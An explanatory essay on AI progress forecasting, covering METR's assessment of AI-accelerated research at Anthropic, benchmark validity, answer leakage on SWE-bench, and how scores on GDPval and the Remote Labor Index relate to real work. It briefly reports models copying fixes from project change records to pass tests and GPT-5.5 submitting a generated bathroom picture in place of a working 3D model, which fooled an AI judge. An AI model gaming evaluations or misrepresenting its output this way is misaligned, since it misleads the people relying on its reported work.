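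OpenAI made reinforcement learning work for long chains of reasoning in a general-purpose language model. The blogger foxphilip, in *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, calls this a conceptual breakthrough and adds that such breakthroughs are hard to anticipate. But AlphaZero and the feedback training behind ChatGPT had already used reinforcement learning. OpenAI's work took ingenuity, though it is hard to say whether it was a new idea about how to build learning systems or a very good use of an old one.

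### How large does an idea have to be?

Compute-equivalent gains at least allow a rough comparison of size:

| Change | Estimated gain |
|---|---:|
| From LSTMs to early Transformers, at 2023 budgets | 352 |
| From conventional to reasoning models | 10 |
| Better balance between model size and data, at 2023 budgets | 3.7 |
| Smaller refinements up to 2023, combined | 2.6 |

If we count only changes as large as the Transformer, this table contains one. Demski uses a lower threshold and counts both reasoning models and the feedback training behind ChatGPT, which gives about one change every two years.

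Forecasts of AGI depend heavily on how often new ideas arrive. In Benson-Tilsen's model, ideas arrive at random. If AGI needs five more and they arrive once a decade on average, the chance of getting all five within ten years is about 0.4%. If they arrive every two years on average, the chance is 56%.

That comparison is unfair because it counts smaller ideas among those already found but not among those still missing. Someone who counts smaller ideas might think AGI needs 25 more of them. At one every two years, those would take 50 years on average, as long as five larger ideas at one per decade. Demski and Benson-Tilsen have not agreed on how large an idea must be to count or on how many are still missing, and they would need to agree on both to forecast a date.

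Efficiency may also be the wrong way to compare the ideas Benson-Tilsen has in mind. Suppose a new method let AI form concepts in a way that present methods couldn't match with any amount of computing power. Its compute-equivalent gain would be infinite on a test of that ability, but might be close to 1, which would mean almost no gain, on every benchmark researchers now use.

### Can AI supply the missing ideas?

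If AI could find the missing ideas, their size would matter less. The best outside evidence on whether it can is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff spent eleven weeks on it, conducted about 15 interviews and saw data on training methods, computing power and unreleased models.

*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes the finding that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before on the company's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. It also quotes METR's overall estimate of a speed-up of about 2 times on well-specified tasks, though METR would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno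 a la IA* (2026), METR attributed about 80% of the current speed-up to the use of AI but considered that figure very uncertain.

The formula $C=A\cdot T$ can be used to estimate how much methods would have to improve for the index to rise twice as fast. Suppose that computing power normally grows by a factor of 4.1 a year and methods improve by a factor of 2.7, so that $C$ grows by a factor of about 11. If the index follows the logarithm of $C$, then $C$ would have to grow by a factor of about 120 a year to double the index's pace. If computing power kept growing at its normal rate, methods would have to improve by a factor of about 30 a year. The inputs are historical figures for the whole industry, not Anthropic's own, but they show that the index could hardly double its pace without a much larger change in methods.

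Outsiders can't tell whether that change included any new ideas. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, because publishing it could help other developers go faster. A hundred refinements could have produced the same index as one breakthrough. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish summarised METR as concluding that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training on its own. METR also acknowledged that the index favours tasks that are easy to check, and that Anthropic's earlier progress may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look more impressive.

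Employees gave much higher figures. In informal polls, users of Anthropic's best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive, twice what staff had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5, according to The Indian Express's *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026). METR treated these answers as very weak evidence, partly because faster individuals don't make a whole company faster by the same amount. In an update on its trials with software developers, METR (2026) also noted that AI made tasks take 19% longer in early 2025 and that the developers' own estimates of their speed-up were unreliable.

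In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's staff merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024. Thomas Kwa (2026), who works at METR but was giving a personal opinion, argues that this implies each researcher works more than twice as fast. If coding used to take half of a researcher's time, and every experiment needs a fixed amount of other work, then even instant coding would let the researcher run only twice as many experiments and write only twice as much code. An eightfold rise suggests that researchers have found ways to use code, which is now quicker to write, in place of other work.

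Kwa assumes that the new code is as good and as concise as the old, and others at METR disagree with the conclusion. Anthropic itself says that the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, according to The Decoder. A commenter on Kwa's note described testing many more product ideas than before but finding good ones about as often. This is one person's experience with products rather than research, but Benson-Tilsen would expect the same in AI research if good ideas are the bottleneck.

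Anthropic has described three levels of responsibility that its employees pass through. New employees carry out tasks someone else has specified, such as fixing a broken button. More experienced employees get a goal and design the approach, and the most senior decide which problems are worth working on. Conceptual breakthroughs would mostly come from the two higher levels.

In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. People supervised the work, and Anthropic's own models supplied the ratings behind the estimate. The figure suggests that Claude now does much more than carry out specified tasks, but it doesn't measure how original the work was. A model can lead a project after a person has chosen the question. The word "led" may also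 overstate Claude's role, since employees told METR that AI was speeding up research mainly by assisting people.

New methods alone might not keep raising capability. In an extreme version of the model in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, better methods stop helping once capability reaches a limit set by computing power, and it can't rise further until developers add more. METR saw no evidence of a serious bottleneck at Anthropic in the next 12 months, but it had changed its mind several times and was not confident.

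By contrast, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...*, Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, with no significant speed-up, even though AI wrote most of the company's production code. People still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, had scored above the trend, but the company attributed this to more computing power and organisational investment. The index measures how capable the models are, so it can't show whether a person or an AI thought of an improvement.

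Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, said in an interview published on 29 November that recursive self-improvement, meaning AI helping to build its successors, was a major factor in the lab's recent gains (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*). This gives AI more credit than the October report did, but doesn't necessarily contradict it. If improvements are getting harder to find, a lab may need more and more help from AI just to keep up its old pace.

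## Does a high score show the ability a test is named for?

Google DeepMind and Anthropic both use capability indices to judge how fast they are progressing, and an index can be no more informative than the scores it combines. A test has construct validity to the degree that it measures the ability its makers say it does. Psychologists developed the idea for traits that nobody can observe directly, such as personality, and AI researchers have the same difficulty with "reasoning" and "intelligence".

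Whether a test is valid depends partly on what its scores are taken to show. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) consider GSM8K, a popular set of maths problems, to be a generally valid test of primary-school maths. Its creators also presented it as a probe of reasoning, which is harder to justify because solving the problems takes reading comprehension and arithmetic as well.

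### How carefully researchers check their tests

Bean and colleagues searched 46,114 papers from six leading conferences between 2018 and 2024 for new language model benchmarks. A keyword search and a language model narrowed these to 522 papers, which 29 experts read, keeping 445. Of these, 78.2% defined what they were trying to measure, but the experts considered 47.8% of the definitions contested. About 41% of the benchmarks therefore had a definition that most researchers would accept. Of the 445 papers, 53.4% gave any evidence of construct validity, meaning that the benchmark measures what it is meant to measure, and 16.0% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty when comparing models.

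These percentages are approximate, since two experts who read the same paper agreed only moderately often. The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies released without a conference paper. And a test can be valid even if its paper includes no argument for its validity. But the review shows that a reader can't assume somebody has checked whether a benchmark measures the ability it is named for.

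The problem is worst for the broadest abilities, such as intelligence. To check whether a test measures intelligence, one must first choose a definition, and Nguyen (2026), in *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence*, mentions a collection of some 70. Nguyen also observes that what counted as intelligence shifted as machines succeeded at tasks that had once seemed hard.

### What leaked answers do to a score

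Suppose a model can really solve a share $a$ of a test's items and has memorised the answers to a share $m$. If the memorised items are no easier or harder for it than the others, its score is

$$S=m+(1-m)a$$

A model that can solve half the items on a test and has memorised the answers to a random 30% of them will score 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.5, or 65%, on average. The score depends on which items it memorised, and would be 50% if it could already solve all of those items and 80% if it could solve none of them.

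Leakage also helps weak models more than strong ones. If two models have each memorised 30% of the test, one that could otherwise solve 20% of the items scores 44%, and one that could otherwise solve 80% scores 86%, so a real difference of 60 points shrinks to 42.

Researchers have looked for leakage most thoroughly in SWE-bench, which consists of real bugs from twelve open-source Python projects. A model receives the bug report and the code from before the repair, and has to write a fix that passes hidden tests. In 2024, OpenAI published SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 of these tasks that engineers had checked. Epoch AI points out that it mainly tests whether a model can fix simple bugs in a few well-known projects, which is a small part of software engineering.

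In *The SWE-Bench Illusion*, Liang, Garg and Zilouchian Moghaddam (2025) gave models a bug report and the project's name, but no code, and asked which file contained the bug. OpenAI's o3 model was right 76% of the time on SWE-bench Verified. Some reports mention the file, and a programmer can often guess a file's name, so that figure alone doesn't prove that o3 had memorised the answers. But on equally popular projects outside SWE-bench, the best models were right only about 55% of the time. When Liang and colleagues removed reports that mentioned a file path, o3 was right 70% of the time on SWE-bench Verified and 47% of the time on the outside projects.

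They also showed models the lines of code just before a fix, without the bug report, and asked them to continue the code. Claude 4 Opus reproduced at least one part of the original fix exactly in 31.6% of tasks. Some of these matches may be short repairs that any competent programmer would write the same way.

These experiments measure what models remember, but not how much that memory raises their scores. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) cites Liang and colleagues for the claim that leaked solutions and weak tests inflate success rates severalfold, but Liang and colleagues give no such figures.

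A bug report can also reveal part of the answer. *BenchChecker* (2026), a study of bug-fixing benchmarks, examined 61 tasks that models had solved, and in 35 of them the report included a specific case that triggered the bug. One report recommended the same change that the official fix made. The study also examined 25 bugs that models had failed to fix and whose fixes they had not seen, and none of those reports contained an explicit hint about the solution. Real bug reports contain hints, so using them isn't cheating, but a model that succeeds with them may struggle to diagnose a bug without them.

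### When the marking is wrong

Memorisation inflates scores, but wrong answer keys usually lower them. About 6.5% of MMLU's questions have wrong keys. Suppose a model never happens to match one. If it scores 90%, it is right on about 96.3% of the correctly keyed questions, and if it scores 92%, on about 98.4%. A gain of only two points therefore means that its error rate on those questions has more than halved. The extent of the problem varies between tests. Margondai and colleagues cite an audit by Epoch AI that found the large majority of questions valid in GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions.

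Automatic checks on code can fail correct programs and pass incorrect ones. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) described an audit of 138 tasks that o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of the tasks. Most often the tests were too strict. In one task, they looked for a function called `get_annotation`, which was not in the instructions, so a working program that used a different name would fail.

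The audit found about 82 faulty tasks, or 16% of the benchmark. If all of them were impossible, a model could legitimately score at most about 84%. The best models had already reached 80.9%. The audit covered only tasks that a strong model often failed, so it was much better suited to finding tests that were too strict than tests that were too lenient.

Memorisation helps more when tests are too strict. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that should have been almost impossible. One required a setting called `edit_only` that the instructions did not explicitly specify. In its reasoning, the model recalled that the setting had appeared in a later version of the software. A better programmer who did not know that version would probably have failed.

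When OpenAI gave up SWE-bench Verified, it recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a successor, with longer and more realistic tasks. The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark* noted a possible strategic motive, since a contaminated test can make rivals look better. But OpenAI's case also includes its own models, which had memorised answers too.

In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reported that about 30% of the 731 public tasks in the successor, SWE-Bench Pro, were broken. It withdrew the recommendation to use the benchmark, which had stood for only a few months. AI agents working with a researcher had identified 200 broken tasks, and a separate team of engineers had identified 249. The engineers thought the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks was that the tests checked too little, so an incomplete fix could pass. The agents put the share at 4.1%.

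By the engineers' count, that leaves about 25% of tasks with faults that should make a correct solution fail. A model that solved everything else would score about 75%, but the best model had scored 80.3%. Some models must therefore have passed tasks that looked unfair, perhaps because they guessed what the original programmers did or had already seen it. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' records of past changes.

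*SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a LessWrong post by someone who audited the whole set, put the share of unsolvable tasks at 15% to 24%. The three counts differ, but even at the lowest, unsolvable tasks would hide real differences between models that score above 80%.

### Familiar formats

A model can also do well because it has practised similar questions, even if it has never seen the exact ones. For example, exams that ban calculators use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy. Bean and colleagues point out that success on such problems wouldn't predict how a model handles larger numbers.

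*Recitation over Reasoning* (2025) made small changes to the conditions of well-known elementary problems so that the usual answer no longer applied. Leading models' scores fell by more than 50%, and neither extra instructions nor worked examples eliminated the drop. Apparently the models often recognised the original question and gave its usual answer.

Those models date from early 2025, and such mistakes have since become harder to find. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) describes models that suggest walking to a nearby car wash to get a car cleaned. But models have come close to the average human score on SimpleBench, a systematic test of similar mistakes. People make such careless mistakes too, so a few examples don't show that a model can't reason.

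A test's format affects which models do well on it. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks. For tests of reasoning, comprehension and refusal (declining harmful requests), they compared multiple choice, free answers that had to match a key, and free answers marked by another language model. Two tests tended to rank models more alike if they shared a format or were meant to measure the same ability, but sharing a format had about twice the effect.

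### The same label on different tests

Tests of the same ability should rank models in roughly the same order, and tests of different abilities should produce rankings that differ more. Desai and colleagues found that many benchmarks failed one of these checks.

Pairs of safety tests that both claimed to measure bias, or both claimed to measure refusal, often produced rankings with little or no relation to each other. A developer's rank for bias therefore depends heavily on the choice of test. Bias can take several forms that needn't occur together, so Desai and colleagues don't conclude that the tests are badly made.

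Tests of capability often failed the second check. Model rankings on a reasoning test resembled rankings on knowledge tests about as closely as they resembled rankings on other reasoning tests. Desai and colleagues then hid a fifth of the individual answers and found that they could predict them nearly as well with a single ability score for each model as with separate scores for reasoning and knowledge. A high score on a reasoning test is therefore poor evidence that a model is good at reasoning in particular, whether or not a single general ability explains these results.

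Developers can exploit this disagreement by publishing only some of their results. If two equally good models take ten unrelated tests, each as likely to favour one model as the other, the chance that at least one test favours the first model is $1-(1/2)^{10}$, or 99.9%. Its developer will therefore almost always have a win to report.

The bias test BBQ is the closest to a measured case of a score reflecting a different ability from the one its test is named for. In one question, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model must answer who is strong. The right answer is that the passage doesn't give enough information to tell. A model might choose John because of gender bias or because of careless reasoning. Desai and colleagues found that BBQ's accuracy score agrees more closely with tests of reasoning than with other tests of bias, yet it is often the only bias result that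 companies publish with a new model. They give no evidence that companies choose it for that reason, but a reader could easily mistake better reasoning for less bias.

### How much of a score survives a fresh test?

One response to these complaints is to keep the questions secret, and OpenAI recommends tests that experts write privately. But secrecy makes errors harder to catch. Outsiders could audit SWE-Bench Pro because its tasks were public.

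Another way to avoid leaked answers is to use questions that are newer than the model. At the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, Google DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think scored 35 out of 42 on previously unseen problems, enough for a gold medal. But an olympiad has only six problems, and larger collections of new questions soon become outdated because later models may have trained on them. Epoch AI also uses unsolved mathematical problems whose solutions a computer can check, so there is no answer to leak.

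Researchers can also write a new test similar to an old one and compare models' scores on the two. Bean and colleagues note that models did significantly worse on new problems similar to GSM8K's, probably because of contamination.

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, made a twin of SWE-bench Verified by disguising its code. They reworded the bug reports, renamed the files and functions, changed the order of the code and rewrote parts of it, while keeping the same bugs. `QuerySet`, for example, might become `LedgerSuite`. These are the shares of tasks that each model solved:

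| Model | Original | Disguised | Share of score kept |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 72.8% | 66.8% | 92% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 46.8% | 35.6% | 76% |
| GPT 5.1 | 44.6% | 36.2% | 81% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, on the 300 tasks with the strongest signs of leakage | 56.7% | 42.3% | 75% |

Each model kept most of its score on the disguised test. If we use the disguised score as the true ability in the leakage formula, the first three models scored as though they had memorised between 13% and 18% of the test. In a separate experiment, Chen and colleagues found that each model they tested could recall specific details of the fix or its tests for more than 18% of tasks. That fits the estimate reasonably well, since the models could have solved some of those tasks anyway.

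A model might recognise a bug despite the disguise and remember its fix, which would leave the disguised score too high. The disguise might also make the code harder to understand, since good names help programmers, and then the fall in score would overstate memorisation. To test the second possibility, Chen and colleagues disguised 110 tasks that were newer than GPT-5.4-mini, and the model solved 17.27% with or without the disguise. However, that is only 19 tasks. If its success rate had fallen by the same proportion as on SWE-bench Verified, it would have solved four or five fewer, a difference that chance could hide.

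Hardt found that rankings of models can hold even when their scores don't. The table also suggests that large leads hold, though small ones may not. DeepSeek-v4-Flash led GPT-5.4-mini and GPT 5.1 by a wide margin on both versions. GPT-5.4-mini was 2.2 points ahead of GPT 5.1 on the original and 0.6 points behind on the twin, though differences that small may be due to chance.

Rankings are most reliable when every model has had the same exposure to the test, which was roughly true of the image-recognition systems Hardt studied. If one model can solve 50% of the items and has memorised the answers to 30% of the rest, it scores 65% and beats a model that can solve 60% and has memorised nothing. Using a different harness can also reorder models, because it can change a score by more than the 15 points that memorisation adds in this example, as it did for GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3.

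### From single scores to trends

A flaw that stays the same can make a single benchmark score misleading without distorting the trend much. The best pass rate on SWE-Bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks were broken, the early model solved at most a third of the sound tasks and the later model solved at least about 72% of them. These limits assume that the early model passed none of the broken tasks and the later model passed all of them. Broken tasks therefore can't explain most of the rise, although copied or memorised solutions could explain some of it.

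Leakage distorts a trend when it grows from one model to the next. If every model in a series can solve half of a test unaided, but successive models have memorised 0%, 10%, 20% and 30% of it, scores rise from 50% to 55%, 60% and 65% without any real progress. Something like this may have happened on SWE-bench Verified. When Liang and colleagues asked models to continue the code before a fix, the share of tasks with an exact match rose from 12% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 32% for Claude 4 Opus, though it hardly differed among OpenAI's GPT models.

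A large error in one score may make little difference to a forecast if the trend is steep. Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon fell when METR left out the tasks it had published. If leakage explained the whole drop, the correction would be about three-quarters of a doubling, which is less than three months of progress at one doubling every 3.6 months.

Using many tests reduces some faults but not others. Wrong answer keys in a science exam and over-strict tests in a coding benchmark are unrelated, so such errors partly cancel out in an average. An evaluator who chooses the tests in advance and publishes every result can prevent selective reporting. In October 2026 Epoch AI also began publishing reviews of benchmarks' quality, which should make it easier to leave out the bad ones. But averaging doesn't correct for leakage that grows on most public tests at once, or for training that suits a format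 they share. And if reasoning tests and knowledge tests rank models alike, adding more of both makes the trend more precise without making it clearer which ability is improving.

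## Do benchmark scores predict performance at real work?

A test can measure an ability accurately and still predict poorly how useful a model will be at work. The usual example is GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Specialists wrote it in 2023 and tried one another's questions to make sure they were hard for people from other fields. On the 198 hardest questions, experts with PhDs score 65% and skilled people from other fields score 34%, even with web access, according to the list of tests accompanying Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark*.

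Tom Adamczewski, the engineer behind MirrorCode, said on Epoch AI's podcast that if somebody had told him in 2020 that AI would solve GPQA questions, he would have predicted much larger effects on the economy and society than he saw when models were scoring about 50%. That score is not very good, since each question has four options and a model could reach 50% by knowing a third of the answers and guessing the rest. But models kept improving, and by May 2026 Epoch AI considered GPQA clearly saturated, so low scores no longer explain the gap between benchmark performance and wider effects.

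Greg Burnham, who leads the benchmarking team there, thinks people expected too much. A high GPQA score suggests that a model can answer other self-contained, graduate-level science questions, but the test was never meant to measure how much that helps a working scientist. Burnham would rather build tests from tasks that people already care about, so that nobody has to generalise far from the results. Adamczewski finds it hard to say which tasks count as similar, and suspects that long, complicated work is inherently difficult to capture in a benchmark. If so, people will keep being disappointed in the same way. Burnham replies that rising scores did indicate something big, since investors and customers now spend huge sums on AI, even if people were wrong about the form it would take and how soon it would come.

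### Tests built from paid work

OpenAI designed *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) to resemble what people do in their jobs. It covers 44 occupations that people do mostly on a computer, chosen from nine large sectors of the US economy. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work, and a task takes a person about seven hours on average. In one task, an account manager at a medical equipment company has to prepare a quote for a client. The model gets the request and a spreadsheet of prices, looks up the relevant standards online and produces an Excel file.

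Experts in the same occupation score a model by comparing its work with a professional's, without being told which is which, and picking the better one or calling it a tie. OpenAI did this for 220 of the tasks. Two experts agreed 71% of the time, and the blinding was imperfect because xAI's Grok occasionally referred to itself by name. In the first results, Claude Opus 4.1 did best, matching or beating the professional on 47.6% of tasks. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) reports that the record was 74% by February 2026, and LLM Reference's *GDPval* lists 84.9% for GPT-5.5 in April.

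OpenAI now also uses GDPval v2, an internal successor that it built from longer projects in fields such as consulting and finance. In November, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reported GPT-6.2 Astra's result as a gain of 6.2 points over GPT-6 Astra, which doesn't show how either model compares with a person. Artificial Analysis runs the original GDPval tasks but compares models only with one another, on a scale that works like chess ratings. Its results show that a model that is better in general is not always better at office work. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that GPT-6 Astra scored about 45 points lower than the older GPT-5.6 Sol, which means a judge would prefer the older model's work about 56% of the time.

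The Remote Labor Index, from the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, tests AI on projects that clients paid for. Freelancers on Upwork supplied 240 of them, including a 3D model and animations for a set of earbuds. According to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, the average project took 29 hours and cost $633, but a few big projects raise those averages, and the medians are 11.5 hours and $200. Three reviewers compare the AI's work with the freelancer's and decide by majority whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least as good.

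When the index launched in October 2025, the best AI agent, Manus, succeeded on 2.5% of projects. The record was still only 4% in February 2026. Claude Fable 5 then scored 15.8%, or about 38 of the 240 projects, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. That is still the highest score on the leaderboard.

Three of OpenAI's models have results on both tests, although the settings were not identical:

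| Model | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---:|---:|
| GPT-5 | 39% | 1.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 71% | 2.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 85% | 6.3% |

A reader might expect GPT-5.5 to replace most office workers after seeing only the GDPval column, or think it nearly useless after seeing only the other.

### Why the two tests disagree

Most of the difference probably comes from the kind of work. GDPval tasks mostly involve research and writing, while the Remote Labor Index includes only projects that reviewers can judge by looking or listening, so it has a lot of design, video and 3D modelling. Models are weaker at these. Staff at Epoch AI laid out and labelled the pieces of some IKEA furniture, then asked models which step of the manual first used each piece. The best models were right about 40% of the time. People seemed able to do the whole exercise in well under half an hour.

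The Center for AI Safety found that models' success on the Remote Labor Index hardly varied with the time a project had taken the freelancer, and if anything rose slightly for longer projects. On GDPval, by contrast, models did worse on longer tasks. Models can finish some coding or digital art in minutes that would take a person hours, but they fail at transcribing music, which a skilled musician can do quickly. A time horizon measured on software is therefore a poor guide to which freelance projects a model can do.

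The standard for success also differs, because a client may reject a whole project over one serious fault. If a project has 20 parts and a model gets each one right 90% of the time, independently of the others, it completes the project 12% of the time. At 95% per part it completes 36%, and at 99% it completes 82%. A score that counts only completed projects can therefore stay near zero while models improve a great deal, then rise quickly. The same effect appears in Agents' Last Exam, a set of 122 professional tasks. Snorkel AI lists Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 77.4% with partial credit, but it passed only 45.9% of the tasks.

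Some failures on the Remote Labor Index came from the harness. At first, models had one hour per project, and much of the software they needed was missing. Brand and Burnham report that Claude Opus 4.5 still scored only about 4% after the developers extended the time limit and installed more programs, so those limits can't have been the main problem. For the latest tests, models had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications and a second AI agent that criticised each draft. Fable 5 also had a budget of $150 per project, compared with the usual $50, because it costs more to run. These changes probably account for some of the rise to 15.8%, though nobody has measured how much.

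### What happens when people use AI

Even on GDPval's own tasks, a high score translates into a smaller saving of time, because somebody has to check the work. Suppose a professional asks a model for a draft, reviews it and, if it isn't good enough, does the whole task alone. Patwardhan and colleagues write the expected time as

$$T=M+R+(1-w)H$$

where $M$ is the model's working time, $R$ is the time for the review, $H$ is the time the professional would need alone and $w$ is the chance that the draft is good enough. On average, $H$ was 404 minutes and $R$ was 109. GPT-5 took between four and five minutes and had a $w$ of 0.39, so the expected time was about 360 minutes, and the professional would work 1.12 times as fast. With GPT-4o, which had a $w$ of only 0.125, using AI would have wasted time.

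If we put GPT-5.5's 85% into the formula and leave everything else unchanged, the professional works 2.3 times as fast. A perfect model would raise that only to 3.6 times, unless people also learned to review its work faster or stopped checking it. But unchecked answers could do damage that the formula leaves out. Among the tasks that GPT-5 lost, experts rated about 3% of its answers catastrophic, meaning harmful or dangerously wrong.

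In an early-2025 trial, METR found that experienced developers took 19% longer to complete programming tasks when they could use AI. The sixteen developers chose 246 tasks from open-source projects they knew well, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. They expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut it by 20%. Most of them used Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, which were among the best models on coding benchmarks at the time.

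In a follow-up that METR began later that year, AI cut task time by an estimated 18% for developers who had taken part before and by 4% for new recruits, though both margins of error included no effect. METR believes the true savings were larger, because 30% to 50% of the developers said they had held back some tasks they did not want to do without AI. The tasks on which AI helped most were therefore the most likely to be missing. This problem gets worse as AI improves, since fewer people will agree to work without it.

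Figures for the whole economy are just as mixed. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* says that generative AI reached nearly 53% of the population within three years, spreading faster than the personal computer or the internet. But Gallup found in the third quarter of 2026 that only 16% of US employees used AI at work every day, while 53% used it at least a few times a year. About a quarter of US businesses use AI, according to Census Bureau figures that Fortune reported in December.

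In *The state of AI in 2026*, the consultancy McKinsey found that the share of companies reporting any effect of AI on operating profit stayed at 37%. This is weak evidence that AI's effect has stopped growing, because a company that gained 1% last year and 10% this year would be counted the same way in both years. Profits also leave out benefits to consumers, which Stanford HAI estimates at $172 billion a year in the United States.

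Upwork, which supplied the projects for the Remote Labor Index, offers a more direct comparison. SmarterArticles' *Your Expertise Is Now a Commodity* (2026) describes a study by Auyon Siddiq and Niuniu Zhang at UCLA, who followed nearly 50,000 Upwork freelancers until March 2026. They found that demand fell by about 7% in the kinds of work most exposed to language models. In November, OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a study with Upwork, found that projects involving AI had larger budgets and took more hours. A model's score on the Remote Labor Index does not predict how much freelance work will disappear, because clients may do some of the work themselves with AI's help or order bigger projects.

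### Three explanations of the gap

AI may have less effect on work than its benchmark scores suggest because it lacks a necessary ability, because people and companies are slow to use it, or because the benchmarks leave out the context and coordination that real jobs require. These explanations lead to different predictions.

Slow adoption surely explains some of the national figures. Patwardhan and colleagues point out that electricity and computers took years or decades to spread, partly because organisations had to change how they worked. But if slow adoption were the only cause, people who already use AI would get the gains that the scores suggest. The programmers in METR's first trial were slower with AI, and slow adoption can't explain that unless they needed more practice with it. It also doesn't affect the Remote Labor Index, where models do the work without a company having to adopt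 them first.

The tests leave out much of the context of real work. A GDPval prompt contains everything the model needs to know, whereas an employee often has to find that out. When OpenAI cut the prompts to 42% of their original length by removing details such as where to find the data and how to approach the problem, GPT-5 did worse and struggled to work out what was missing. Real work also involves other people and changing goals, and Lee observes that colleagues may disagree about whether somebody did it well. Employers also find it hard to judge people on such work, so a better test of AI may first require a better way to assess people.

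However, missing context can't explain the low scores on the Remote Labor Index. Its projects exclude work that requires talking to the client, and the brief and files contain all the necessary information. When an AI model has a day to work and the right software but still delivers a bad 3D model, it probably lacks the ability. The reason might only be that AI models have had little practice with design software, not that they lack the deeper kind of ability that supporters of the new-ideas view have in mind.

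The three explanations can also combine, as an invented example shows. Suppose tasks like GDPval's make up half of a job and AI makes them 2.3 times as fast, as in the calculation for GPT-5.5. By the same reasoning that Kwa applied to coding at Anthropic, the whole job gets faster by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{0.5+0.5/2.3}\approx 1.39$$

If 16% of employees work this way and nobody else uses AI, total output rises by about 6%. With the same number of users, a model with a perfect GDPval score would raise output by 9%, but if everyone used the existing model, output would rise by 39%. Modest economic effects could therefore mean that benchmarks are accurate and AI is very capable but few people use it, or that AI lacks something important, so they are poor evidence about how far away AGI is.

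### Is there a "growing chasm"?

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable and open-ended tasks. They expect AI to keep improving quickly but think the pace of its effects will depend more on human and organisational change than on capability. If they are right about the chasm, trends on machine-marked benchmarks will become less and less informative about open-ended work.

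Wei's verifier's law gives a reason to expect a gap between benchmark scores and performance at real work, since nobody has a cheap and reliable way to mark much open-ended work. The Center for AI Safety tried to build an AI judge for the Remote Labor Index and adjusted it until it matched human reviewers on older models. On newer models it passed far too many projects, including 17.9% of GPT-5.5's, when people had passed 6.3%. In one project, GPT-5.5 supplied an attractive picture of a bathroom that it had made with an image generator, though its 3D model was crude and malformed. To catch this, a judge has to inspect the 3D file, which requires the same skills that the AI models lack. Training a model against a judge that misses such fakes might make the fakes more convincing.

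METR's November results also fit the claim. Time horizons on checkable tasks were doubling every few months, while METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. But these results show a gap at only one point in time. To show that the gap is growing, researchers need scores on the same open-ended tasks at several dates.

The Remote Labor Index has such a record, but it doesn't clearly support the claim. Between late 2025 and mid-2026, the best score rose 13 points on the Remote Labor Index and 37 points on GDPval, so the gap between them widened in points. The odds of success (successes per failure) for the best score rose about sevenfold on the Remote Labor Index and sixfold on GDPval. From GPT-5 to GPT-5.5 alone, the odds rose about fourfold on the Remote Labor Index and ninefold on GDPval. The answer therefore depends on the units and the models compared, and changes to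 the harness make it even less certain.

Neither test is clearly verifiable or clearly open-ended. "Verifiable" can mean that a program can mark the result, or that the instructions make clear what a good result would be. Both tests largely meet the second definition, but neither meets the first. METR's request for a useful new evaluation meets neither definition. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan's claim is most plausible for this kind of open-ended work, for which there is hardly any trend data.

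The claim would look wrong if models improved about as fast on open-ended work as on machine-marked tasks over several generations, with the same harness and human judges. The cause of the improvement would also matter. If developers first had to invent an automatic way to mark each kind of work, the difference between verifiable and open-ended tasks would be real, even if it shrank. If models got better at open-ended work without training on automatic marks, that would be much stronger evidence against the claim.

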